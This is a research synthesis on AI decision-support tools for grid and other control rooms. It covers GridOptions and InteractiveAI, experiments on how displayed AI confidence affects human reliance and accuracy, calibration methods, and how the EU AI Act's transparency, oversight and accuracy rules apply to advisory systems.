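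Experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing evidence for and against each option improves decisions. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with a standard recommendation and with an explanation alone. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that participants in that experiment engaged with the evidence and made better decisions without taking more time. Its own experiment found no significant improvement, and participants made little use of the evidence.

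The difference in engagement may explain the conflicting results, since evidence can't help someone who doesn't read it. If so, adding long lists of arguments to an already crowded control room screen is unlikely to help much. The screen could instead show the options side by side, so that the operator sees their main strengths and weaknesses without having to ask.

### How GridOptions produces a set of options

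GridOptions, the tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, is a working example of evaluative AI. The first version covers part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the usual power flows and operators can reconfigure nine substations. In the evening, operators check whether the next day's schedule is safe. GridOptions gives them a choice of plans, each setting the grid's layout for every hour.

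The layouts differ in how lines connect to busbars, the conductors inside a substation. A switch called a coupler joins two busbars, and opening it splits the substation into two separate points on the grid. Viebahn and colleagues describe the process:

1. Remove unsuitable layouts, including those with more than three open couplers and those in which a single outage would cut off part of the grid. Calculate the flows for the rest at every time step, with and without outages, using simplified equations.
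2. Keep the layouts that stay within limits for the longest part of the day. The tool first picks the longest-lasting layout, then repeatedly fills in the time step with the fewest choices. The developers call this "Tetris selection".
3. Build a network of possible choices, in which each point is one layout at one time and each connection has a cost based on line loading and switching. A shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest routes through the day. Different random weights on the objectives produce different routes, and the tool adds plans that keep one layout all day.
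4. Sort the plans into groups according to which substations they switch, usually four or five groups. From each group, take the best plan on each objective, the plan with the best average, and several that switch at few times of the day.
5. Recalculate the remaining 20 to 30 plans with the operators' usual simulation software.
6. Show the plans in a table. For each hour, it gives the highest line loading with the whole grid available and after an outage, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds.

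Step 4 makes the options differ in practice as well as in score. If a maintenance crew is working at one substation, the operator can look for a plan that uses another, even if the software doesn't know about the crew.

More variety also makes more work for operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. TenneT's first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans. Developers ran steps 1 to 4 on past days and updated the list perhaps once a month after discussing new plans with operators, so the tool only had to do steps 5 and 6 each day. This also avoided long waits for the calculation. However, the shortlist may not include the best plan for an unusual day.

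The table shows the expected impact on line loading and what an outage would do. It doesn't show how likely the outage is, or how likely the plan is to work if the forecast is wrong. An operator could see 96% loading for two plans without knowing that one depends much more on the wind forecast.

### What the user study tested

In Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, all eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust. Three of them later carried out broader tasks while the researchers recorded how they used the tool, then rated its usability and their workload. All scores run from 0 to 100:

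| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four completed everything without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. In the recorded sessions, the operators followed the 20 steps the designers expected, which included opening the tool, looking for overloaded hours and lines, comparing plans, and checking the switching actions. However, they sometimes skipped the last two steps, which show the exact switching actions, because they already knew them.

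The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence than they look. Only three people gave them, and the researchers chose two of those three because they had done very well in the earlier tasks. A workload score of zero with the tool doesn't mean the job itself is easy, and the researchers say a more stressful situation might give different results.

Task success measured whether operators could find and use the right parts of the interface. No test case contained a poor recommendation, so the study does not show whether operators would catch one. An operator who accepted every plan without thinking could have scored high on task success. The moderate trust score does not show whether operators would catch a bad plan either, because someone can say they distrust AI and still accept one from it.

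### Different options as protection against model error

Offering several options can also help when the model is wrong. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with the cheapest solution according to the model, then searches for grid layouts that use different switches but cost at most 5% more. One of these may better fit considerations the model leaves out, such as an operator's preferences.

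The program first generates 100 alternatives. An evaluator ranks them, and the program uses the ten best to guide a search for 100 more. On a 118-bus test grid, most of the first alternatives did better than the cheapest solution on a measure of total line loading that was not part of the search criteria. Using the ranking to guide the second search improved the typical result further. But the method did not find simpler layouts, which operators generally prefer.

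Formulas evaluated the layouts in place of a person's judgment or a more detailed simulation, and no operator took part. Nobody could carefully rank 100 layouts during a shift, so the researchers also tried ten. With ten, typical results were slightly worse and the best results no longer appeared.

Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, calculated every worthwhile trade-off for one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. The four objectives were line loading after an outage, the number of open couplers, the number of layout changes, and the time spent away from the normal layout. In the normal layout, loading after the worst outage would have reached 144% of the limit. One plan kept it to about 80% with five layout changes.

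Once the flows for each layout were available, the calculation found 83 distinct trade-offs in less than three minutes. The researchers also designed an evolutionary search for this problem, which repeatedly combines and alters good plans, but its best version found only nine of the 83. The evolutionary search also missed every plan that avoided overloads after an outage. An operator who saw only its results could have wrongly concluded that switching would not solve the problem. The full set is also limited because the calculation uses simplified flow equations and treats the forecasts as certain.

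About 164 million plans produced these 83 trade-offs, an average of roughly two million each. Two plans can therefore have identical scores but switch different substations. If a breaker fails to open at one substation, a plan that doesn't use that breaker may still work. A screen that removes plans with duplicate scores would hide this alternative, so it should also compare which equipment the plans depend on. Alternatives that use different equipment don't protect against errors that affect every plan, such as a wrong wind forecast.

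### Matching the detail to the time available

An operator can study 20 plans in an hour but not in five minutes. Mussi and colleagues suggest using Construal Level Theory, which relates the level of detail to factors such as the time available for a decision. They describe six levels, from an executive overview to detailed logs. A related technique, progressive disclosure, shows a summary first and reveals more only when the operator asks for it. GridOptions does this with an overview of plans that leads to line loadings and then to substation drawings.

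The summary still has to include anything that could change the decision. If an option fails only in a storm and a storm is coming, the operator shouldn't have to open a second screen to find out. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation, explores interfaces that adapt to how urgent the situation is. But an interface that rearranges itself could make familiar information harder to find, so it seems safer to keep the main fields in place and remove only the less important ones.

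Ecological interface design draws the limits on what is possible. In air traffic control, a display could shade every heading that would bring an aircraft too close to another. The controller could then check a recommended heading at a glance and see whether a small error would push the aircraft into the shaded area. In a power grid control room, a bar could show a line's loading, its limit, and how much of the remaining margin the next outage would use.

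This lets the operator find a solution even when the system recommends nothing. But a sharp boundary can suggest more certainty than the forecast supports, so an uncertain limit should have a visible margin around it. Mussi and colleagues recommend ecological interfaces but caution that there is little evidence on how greater AI transparency affects response time, workload or awareness of the situation.

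### The InteractiveAI interface

Operators already use many separate screens, and adding another for AI recommendations could make it harder to follow events. In 2020, Marot and colleagues proposed combining control-room information in a single "hypervision" interface. InteractiveAI is one attempt to do this. It began in the Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant project at IRT SystemX, a French research institute. According to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems*, the institute has transferred the technology to RTE and three other organisations. InteractiveAI is also the interface for AINETUS, the open-source package for power grids.

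Mussi and colleagues describe a prototype with four panels. Three show the network's current state, alerts and a timeline of events. The fourth lists recommendations, with KPIs for their impact. In their illustration, a line is at 112% of its limit, and the assistant suggests changing a substation's layout or reducing a generator's output by 3 megawatts.

This layout lets the operator compare a recommendation with the alert that prompted it. The description doesn't include a confidence level for each recommendation, although the panel would be a natural place for one. Mussi and colleagues also suggest that future assistants could estimate an operator's stress from bodily signals and adjust the information on the screen. If the estimate were wrong, the assistant might hide details the operator needed, so the operator should always be able to bring them back.

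### A display for the running example

The table below shows how the running example could look on a screen at 14:00, with an overload forecast for 15:00. The times, N-1 results, reasons for doubt and past records are invented additions to the example.

| | A: switch a substation | B: reschedule generation | C: wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start by | 14:55 | 14:35 | Review at 14:35 |
| Overload persists in | 3 of 100 cases | 1 of 100 cases | 40 of 100 cases |
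| Expected cost compared with waiting | 370,000 euros lower | 350,000 euros lower | Baseline |
| Cost if it works | None | 40,000 euros | None |
| Cost if it fails | 1,000,000 euros | 1,040,000 euros | 1,000,000 euros |
| Meets N-1 afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main doubt | Few similar cases | Wind forecast | Wind forecast |
| Possible check | Full simulation, 4 minutes | New forecast at 14:20 | New forecast at 14:20 |
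| Past failures at this confidence | 5 of 150 | 1 of 120 | 61 of 150 |

The deadline comes first because an option is useless once it is too late to start. Option C includes a review time to remind the operator that waiting beyond 14:35 also rules out option B.

The next line names the event and gives its probability as a count, which makes it easier to compare 3% with 1%. Expected cost compares each option with doing nothing. It is an average, so the two lines below it show the cost if the option works and the cost if it fails.

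The N-1 result needs its own line because the cost figures don't include it. The doubt and the possible check belong together so that the operator can decide how to use the remaining time. The operator could run the simulation for A and look at the new wind forecast before the deadline for B.

The past record lets the operator compare the stated probability with what happened in earlier cases. For A, 5 failures in 150 cases is close to the stated 3%, but it is consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 8%, a range that includes the 5% break-even point with B. The screen should also show that the record covers only recommendations that operators accepted.

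With ten minutes left, the display could show only the deadline, the failure count, the two costs and the N-1 result. Option B should stay visible but greyed out, so that the operator doesn't waste time looking for it.

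## Does showing confidence improve decisions?

The purpose of displaying confidence is to help operators make better decisions. Researchers have often tested its effect by asking online participants simple questions, such as whether a stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. In these tests, displaying confidence usually changes what people do, but it improves their final decisions less often.

### Trust, reliance and the joint decision

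The experiments measure three outcomes. Trust is what people say about the AI, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they accept its recommendations. The quality of the joint decision is how good the final choice is after a person has seen the AI's advice.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and an operator who rejects one always chooses the opposite. One operator accepts 78 of the right recommendations and 17 of the wrong ones. Their underreliance is 2 out of 80 (2.5%), their overreliance is 17 out of 20 (85%), and they make 81 right decisions. Another operator accepts 72 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones, and makes 84 right decisions. The second operator relies on the AI less, and might report less trust in it, but makes better decisions.

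A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a control room operator relies on the system too much, because a good choice can still turn out badly. In the running example, option A is expected to fail 3% of the time, so an operator who accepts it has not overrelied on the system just because the switching fails today.

### More selective reliance, but no gain in accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, recruited 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each case, the workers saw eight facts about a person in the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person's income exceeded $50,000. They then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. They practised on 20 cases before judging 40 more, and they earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents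 for each wrong one.

Half the participants saw the AI's confidence expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". The confidence was well calibrated, and the researchers sampled cases evenly across the range from 50% to 100%.

Seeing the AI's confidence made people more selective about when to rely on its predictions. When confidence was above 80%, they switched to the AI's prediction significantly more often than people who could not see the confidence level. Between 50% and 80%, showing it made little difference. People who were not shown the confidence level relied on the AI about equally in easy and hard cases. By this measure, showing confidence improved trust calibration (p < .001 for the difference in pattern).

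Showing confidence did not significantly change the accuracy of the final decisions. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases tended to be hard for both people and the AI. When the AI had low confidence, people's predictions were no better than the AI's. When it had high confidence, people already agreed with it in most cases, so there were few decisions left to improve.

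The more often the AI and the person are wrong on the same questions, the less any display can improve decisions. Suppose the AI is wrong on 25 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the person on 35. If both are wrong on 20 of them, someone who always knew which one to believe would get 80 right, only five more than the AI alone. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9, and someone who always knew which one to believe would get about 91 right.

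The researchers tried to give people an advantage over the AI by training a second model without marital status, the most useful fact, and telling participants that they had information the model lacked. This did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI. But the second model was still 83% accurate on ordinary test cases, compared with 84% for the full model, so knowing marital status gave people little advantage. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

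Later experiments found similar results. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) found that people who saw the AI's confidence were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for people with no AI. Seeing the confidence increased their agreement with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people received an AI's predictions with or without its confidence. Those who saw the confidence overrelied on the AI less but underrelied on it more, and their accuracy was not significantly different. These experiments all used the same census data, so they are weaker evidence than matching results from three different tasks.

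When an AI is much more accurate than people, its advice can make them more accurate even if they aren't selective about which advice they accept. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of deception detection by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Information about the AI made people accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, and they became more accurate simply because most of the advice was right. Anyone who saw such a gain in a control room could wrongly conclude that the operators had learned to spot bad recommendations.

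### What happens when the confidence is wrong

The 2020 study displayed well-calibrated confidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of confidence that is too high or too low. The researchers asked 126 people on the recruitment site Prolific to identify the city in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants judged each photograph, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. They did this for ten practice photographs and 30 more, without learning whether any answer was right.

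In a second experiment, another 126 people were told before the practice photographs whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They were also shown the right answer after each practice photograph. The table shows how often each group adopted the AI's advice and how much the advice raised their accuracy over their first answers.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Advice adopted, warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, warning and feedback |
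|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

An error of ten percentage points in the stated confidence therefore removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. People followed too much wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much correct advice from the underconfident one. Without a warning, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed that the stated confidence was wrong. This is unsurprising, since these participants never saw the correct answers, and an AI that is right 70% of the time makes only one more mistake in every ten cases than one that is right 80% of the time.

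With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters noticed. People then accepted less wrong advice from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their accuracy gain was not significantly better. They distrusted its answers as well as its confidence percentages, although the answers were as accurate as before.

The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. A warning that gave the actual record, such as "right in 70 of 100 cases at 80% confidence", might cause less distrust. Correcting the percentage before anyone sees it would be better still, and Li and colleagues also consider this the fundamental solution.

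Every group in these experiments saw a confidence level. The results therefore show that showing calibrated confidence levels is better than showing miscalibrated ones, but not that it is better than showing none.

However, Nizri and colleagues describe experiments by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which people made more accurate final decisions when the AI overstated its confidence than when it did not. Overstating confidence can help when people give good advice too little weight, because it makes them more likely to follow that advice. But it also makes them more likely to accept wrong advice.

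### Who is more likely to be right?

An operator should follow an AI recommendation that is more likely to be right than the operator's own choice, even if the AI's confidence is low. For example, if the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the operator's choice has a 50% chance, the operator should follow the AI. Ma, Lei and colleagues therefore estimated both chances for each case.

To estimate how likely a person was to predict correctly, the researchers collected 20 of that person's unaided predictions about income and fitted simple decision rules to them. The person could then edit the rules to better match how they made decisions. The software applied these rules to similar past cases with known answers and used the share of correct results as the estimate for the new case.

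In the main experiment, 289 valid participants each used one of five interfaces for another 20 cases. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| Interface | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's prediction and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both the person's and the AI's chance of being right | 75.8% |
| Person decides first if they are more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's prediction hidden if the person is more likely to be right | 75.4% |

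Only the interface that sometimes asked people to decide first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = .027). The gains from the other two interfaces were similar in size but less certain (p = .078 for both). The new interfaces helped mainly by reducing agreement with wrong predictions. However, hiding the AI's prediction also made people miss some correct advice.

People who saw both estimates and people who sometimes had to decide first found the system more complex than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Nearly a quarter of those who saw both estimates doubted that software could judge their ability. Operators might object more strongly if their employer could see the estimates.

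Such estimates would also be harder to make in a control room, because its records lack outcomes for rejected recommendations, while the census data include an answer for every case. Twenty ordinary cases would also be weak evidence of how well an operator handles a rare double fault.

### Calibrating people's confidence in themselves

Operators may misjudge their own chance of being right as well as the AI's. If an operator is too sure of a bad plan, they may reject a better recommendation even though its stated confidence is accurate. In the 2024 experiment with 94 people, those with less well-calibrated self-confidence tended to show more overreliance and more underreliance on the AI. The correlations were moderate (0.34 and 0.40) and do not show that poor calibration caused the errors.

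Ma, Shi and colleagues then tried three ways to improve self-confidence in a study with 241 people and no AI:

- **Thinking of the opposite:** before stating their confidence, people explained why their answer might be wrong.
- **Betting:** people could bet up to ten coins on each answer, which the researchers later converted into money.
- **Feedback:** people first answered 20 practice questions, learned the right answers, and saw how their stated confidence compared with their accuracy.

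The groups that used thinking of the opposite, betting or feedback all answered more accurately than a group without help. Thinking of the opposite and feedback also improved the calibration of people's self-confidence, but betting did not. Thinking of the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods, which is a drawback for decisions under time pressure. The group without help had the worst-calibrated confidence, but rated it as more appropriate than the thinking-of-the-opposite and feedback groups rated theirs. An operator's belief that their confidence is well calibrated is therefore poor evidence that it is.

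The last study added an AI that was right 75% of the time. Of the study's 117 participants, 57 first received the feedback training. They underrelied on the AI less than the others and were more accurate, but their overreliance was not significantly lower.

It is unclear how much of this benefit came from better use of the AI. The trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. Their training included 20 extra questions with answers, so they may have become better at predicting income themselves. When they initially disagreed with the AI, their final choices were not significantly more accurate than those of the untrained group.

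The training made people more likely to follow whichever side was more confident. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but increased them when the AI was confident and wrong or unconfident and right. Even a calibrated AI produces many cases of the second kind. In the cases the researchers selected for the first study, the AI was right in nine of the ten high-confidence cases and six of the ten low-confidence cases, so 7 of the 20 were either confident and wrong or unconfident and right.

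### Adjusting probabilities to the way people perceive them

Another approach changes the displayed number instead of training the person. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, proposes that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = pᵞ / (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ)

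where γ sets the strength of the distortion. At γ = 0.71, an estimate from a survey of people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 3% feels like about 8%. Nizri and colleagues reversed the formula, so that the number people perceive should match the calibrated probability.

Two experiments tested the adjustment. In one, 150 Mechanical Turk workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 workers acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person handled 20 cases and saw the outcome of each. Different groups saw the model's original probabilities, calibrated ones, adjusted versions of both, or predictions paired with random outcomes.

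In both tasks, people's actions followed the probabilities more closely when these were both calibrated and adjusted than when they were only calibrated. Calibration alone made almost no difference compared with the original model. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, except that the group with random outcomes trusted the system least. Trust ratings alone would therefore not have shown the change in behaviour.

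The study measured how closely actions followed the predictions but did not report whether decisions improved. It therefore gives little reason to adjust probabilities in a control room, where doing so could be dangerous. Reversing the formula exactly would display a 90% chance of success as about 97%, so an operator would see a 10% chance of failure as about 3%. The approximation printed in the paper is accurate near the middle of the scale, but it would display the same 90% as 99.8%, reducing the apparent chance of failure to 0.2%.

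In the running example, the exact reversal would change option A's stated failure probability from 3% to less than 1%. The number would no longer match the system's past record, and an operator who multiplied it by the million-euro loss would underestimate the expected cost. Li and colleagues also warn that changing the stated confidence to influence people could manipulate them into choices that harm them. Showing the true probability alongside the cost of failure is safer.

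### When calibrated confidence does not fit the operator's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated AI confidence can lead a reasonable operator to a worse decision when the operator combines it with their own confidence.

In the following invented example, the system makes 600 recommendations. It states 80% confidence for switching actions and 60% for rescheduling generation. Before seeing these numbers, the operator feels either confident or doubtful about each action. Doubts about switching often come from a field crew's report of a faulty breaker, information the system does not have. Doubts about rescheduling have no good basis.

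| System's confidence | Operator's own view | Recommendations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 60% | Confident | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 80% | Confident | 300 | 280 | 93% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 200 actions it recommends with 60% confidence succeed, as do 320 of the 400 it recommends with 80% confidence. The operator's judgment is also informative, since 85% of actions succeed when the operator is confident and 50% when the operator is doubtful.

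Suppose each success gains one unit, each failure loses one, and rejecting a recommendation gains nothing. The operator should accept every recommendation except those at 80% that they doubt, which gains 300 units. But a doubtful operator would then accept an action at 60% and reject one at 80%, which looks irrational to someone who knows only the two confidence levels. An operator whose willingness to accept never falls as the stated confidence rises can gain at most 280 units.

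The problem disappears if the system's confidence is aligned with the operator's, meaning that the success rate never falls when either confidence rises, provided the other doesn't fall. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, with the groups defined by the operator's own confidence. The operator would enter their view first, and the system would then show 40% for a switching action they doubt and 93% for one they are confident about. The operator could then accept everything above 50% and gain the full 300 units.

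The theory also limits the loss when alignment is imperfect. If the largest violation is α, some rule that follows both confidence levels sensibly comes within

α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the best possible average result. Here u(1,1) and u(1,0) are the values of accepting an action that succeeds or fails, and u(0,1) and u(0,0) are the values of rejecting one that would have succeeded or failed. In the example α is 0.2, because the success rate falls from 60% to 40%, and the limit is 0.5 units per decision. The actual loss is only 20/600, or 0.03 units, so the limit can be far from the real loss.

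The same paper reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice always did better than people alone, but they beat the AI alone only when identifying cities, the task with the best alignment. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution about the conclusion.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later tested alignment directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw the AI's calibrated confidence that the card was red, and could then change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15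 percentage points more often.

Biasing the cards also changed how misleading the players' own evidence was, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison kept the card selection that produced poor alignment and corrected the AI's confidence by multicalibration. This cut the average alignment error by about two-thirds, but players chose the best guess only about two percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when a player's first guess was already the best one, but weak otherwise.

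*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that, in theory, perfect alignment can help people learn more efficiently how best to use the AI's confidence. But multicalibration needs past outcomes for every combination of the operator's and the system's confidence, and control rooms have few failures to learn from. Two operators with different views would also see different probabilities for the same action, which could confuse a discussion between them or a later investigation.

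### From online participants to operators

None of these experiments tested air traffic controllers, grid or train dispatchers, reactor operators or pilots. The GridOptions study involved grid operators but did not test displayed confidence.

The 2020 study found no gain, but operators might do better than its online participants. Those participants knew little about income that the model did not, whereas an operator may know about a field crew's warning or a breaker that stuck last month. Such knowledge helps only if it covers the cases in which the model fails. If the operator and the model rely on the same wrong wind forecast, their errors will overlap, as they did in the experiment.

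The harm from miscalibrated confidence seems more likely to carry over to control rooms, because it does not depend on participants' lack of expertise. An operator cannot tell from a single screen whether a displayed confidence of 90% should be 80%. Someone who uses the system for years may eventually notice, but failures are rare. Online participants worked with AIs that were wrong in about a quarter to a third of cases, so they had more reason to stay alert than operators do.

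Professional experience does not guarantee that people's confidence matches their accuracy either. Ma, Shi and colleagues cite a study that found no consistent link between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy. The training result in their own study may not transfer to control rooms, since it relied on 20 quick questions with known answers. A control room would need a simulator to provide as many comparable cases.

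The prospect-theory adjustment is the hardest to transfer to control rooms. It was based on how the general population perceives probabilities on average, and operators who work with probabilities every day may perceive them differently. Participants also faced small or imaginary stakes. Li and colleagues suggest that people may act more conservatively in high-risk settings, so operators might reject a recommendation shown with 90% confidence that an online participant would accept.

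### Misreading, false authority and workload

The 2020 study suggests that people take displayed confidence into account, because participants relied more on the AI when its confidence was high. But they reacted little to differences between 50% and 80%, and prospect theory suggests that people may also misjudge differences near 0% and 100%. Training can explain what a probability means, and the screen can show the consequences that make a small difference important.

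More seriously, a precise number can make a poor estimate look authoritative. Most people who worked with an overconfident or underconfident AI thought its confidence was appropriate, and telling them otherwise did not significantly improve their decisions. This is a strong reason not to display a percentage until developers have checked it against outcomes. If they cannot check it, the screen could show a message that there are too few similar cases to give a probability.

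Feedback can help operators discover when they rely on the system too much or too little, but it does not always work. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites a study whose title states that feedback based on one scoring rule "Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence". In a control room, feedback based only on accepted recommendations would leave out those the operator was wrong to reject. Simulator training can cover both mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections, because the instructor can show what a rejected action would have done in the simulation.

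The 2023 experiment suggests that asking for the operator's judgement before showing the recommendation can reduce agreement with wrong advice. Everyone in the studies by Zhang et al. and Li et al. gave a first judgement, so we cannot tell from their results whether this step helps. Asking first also takes time, and people in the 2023 experiment found the interface more complex when it sometimes required a first judgement.

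When to ask therefore has to depend on the operator's workload. In the running example, an operator at 14:00 has 35 minutes before the deadline for rescheduling generation, which is enough time to name a preferred option before seeing the system's choice. With ten minutes left, it makes more sense to show everything at once. If the operator's view is still needed to align the system's confidence, pressing a "confident" or "doubtful" button would take only a few seconds.

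## What do the rules require, and how can the requirement be tested?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not require suppliers to state confidence, impact and risk with each AI recommendation. The Act is the main binding text in the European Union, and it sets broader duties for systems classed as high-risk. A grid company that wants all three stated when it buys an AI assistant must therefore write the requirement into its own specification, in terms precise enough to test whether a system meets it.

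The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer. (It also uses "operator" for both, but here the operator is still the person in the control room.)

### What Articles 13, 14 and 15 ask for

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must give its tested and expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. For example, a manual could report that 92% of recommended actions cleared the overload in tests. That would help a company choose a supplier, but an operator still wouldn't know how likely a particular switching action is to work.

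The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system while it runs be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly with systems that give recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong recommendations people may accept. Awareness may not be enough, since telling people that an AI was overconfident did not significantly improve their decisions in the experiment with city photographs.

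The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them, but it doesn't specify which metrics to use. If two assistants both clear 90% of overloads, but one states 90% confidence each time and the other states 99%, a declared accuracy of 90% would be true of both, even though the second is overconfident. The European Commission's *Recital 74* refers more broadly to "performance metrics", which could include calibration, but recitals explain a law's aims and create no duties of their own.

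Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. An assistant that retrains only on recommendations operators accepted could have this problem, because rejected recommendations leave no outcomes to learn from.

None of the three articles requires a probability for each recommendation. A calibrated confidence level would be a good way to help people interpret the output, but a provider could argue that an explanation or a full simulation is enough. Simple compliance checks would not resolve this either. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, tests whether the system's documentation states its accuracy, error rates and limits. A system with poor accuracy can pass that check if its documentation reports the poor accuracy.

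### When an advisory tool counts as a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assistant in a power grid control room therefore falls under Annex III if it is a safety component. An assistant that only gives advice may or may not be one.

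The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, changed the definition of a safety component. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

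The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains in a recital that systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. This might seem to exempt advisory tools, but it only concerns the first way to qualify. Consider three invented products:

- An assistant recommends switching actions to prevent cascading failures. Its purpose is to prevent harm, so it probably qualifies.
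- A tool picks the cheapest of several plans that have all passed a separate N-1 check. Its provider has a reasonable case that it only optimises performance.
- A supplier sells a switching assistant as a convenience for busy operators, but a bad recommendation could black out a hospital. The first route is doubtful, but the second may still apply.

The third case depends on whether a bad recommendation still counts as a cause of the danger once an operator has approved it, which is unclear in the definition. People do accept wrong recommendations, so it would be unwise to assume that approval removes the danger.

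The Act takes a system's intended purpose from its sales material and technical documentation as well as its manual, so advertising that promises fewer blackouts would count even if the manual claims less. A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, but the provider must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. A grid company should ask to see the assessment before buying.

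### Railways, aviation and the later dates

The infrastructure entry in Annex III doesn't mention railways or air traffic. The Act deals with them mainly through Section B of Annex I, a list of existing product laws that includes those on railway interoperability and parts of aviation. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems under those laws, and Articles 13 to 15 do not. According to the Omnibus, the sectoral laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

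The Omnibus adds a paragraph to several articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, future implementing acts on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, which leaves the aviation authorities some freedom in how they do so. The same confidence display could therefore fall directly under Article 14 in a grid control room but under separate aviation rules in an air traffic centre.

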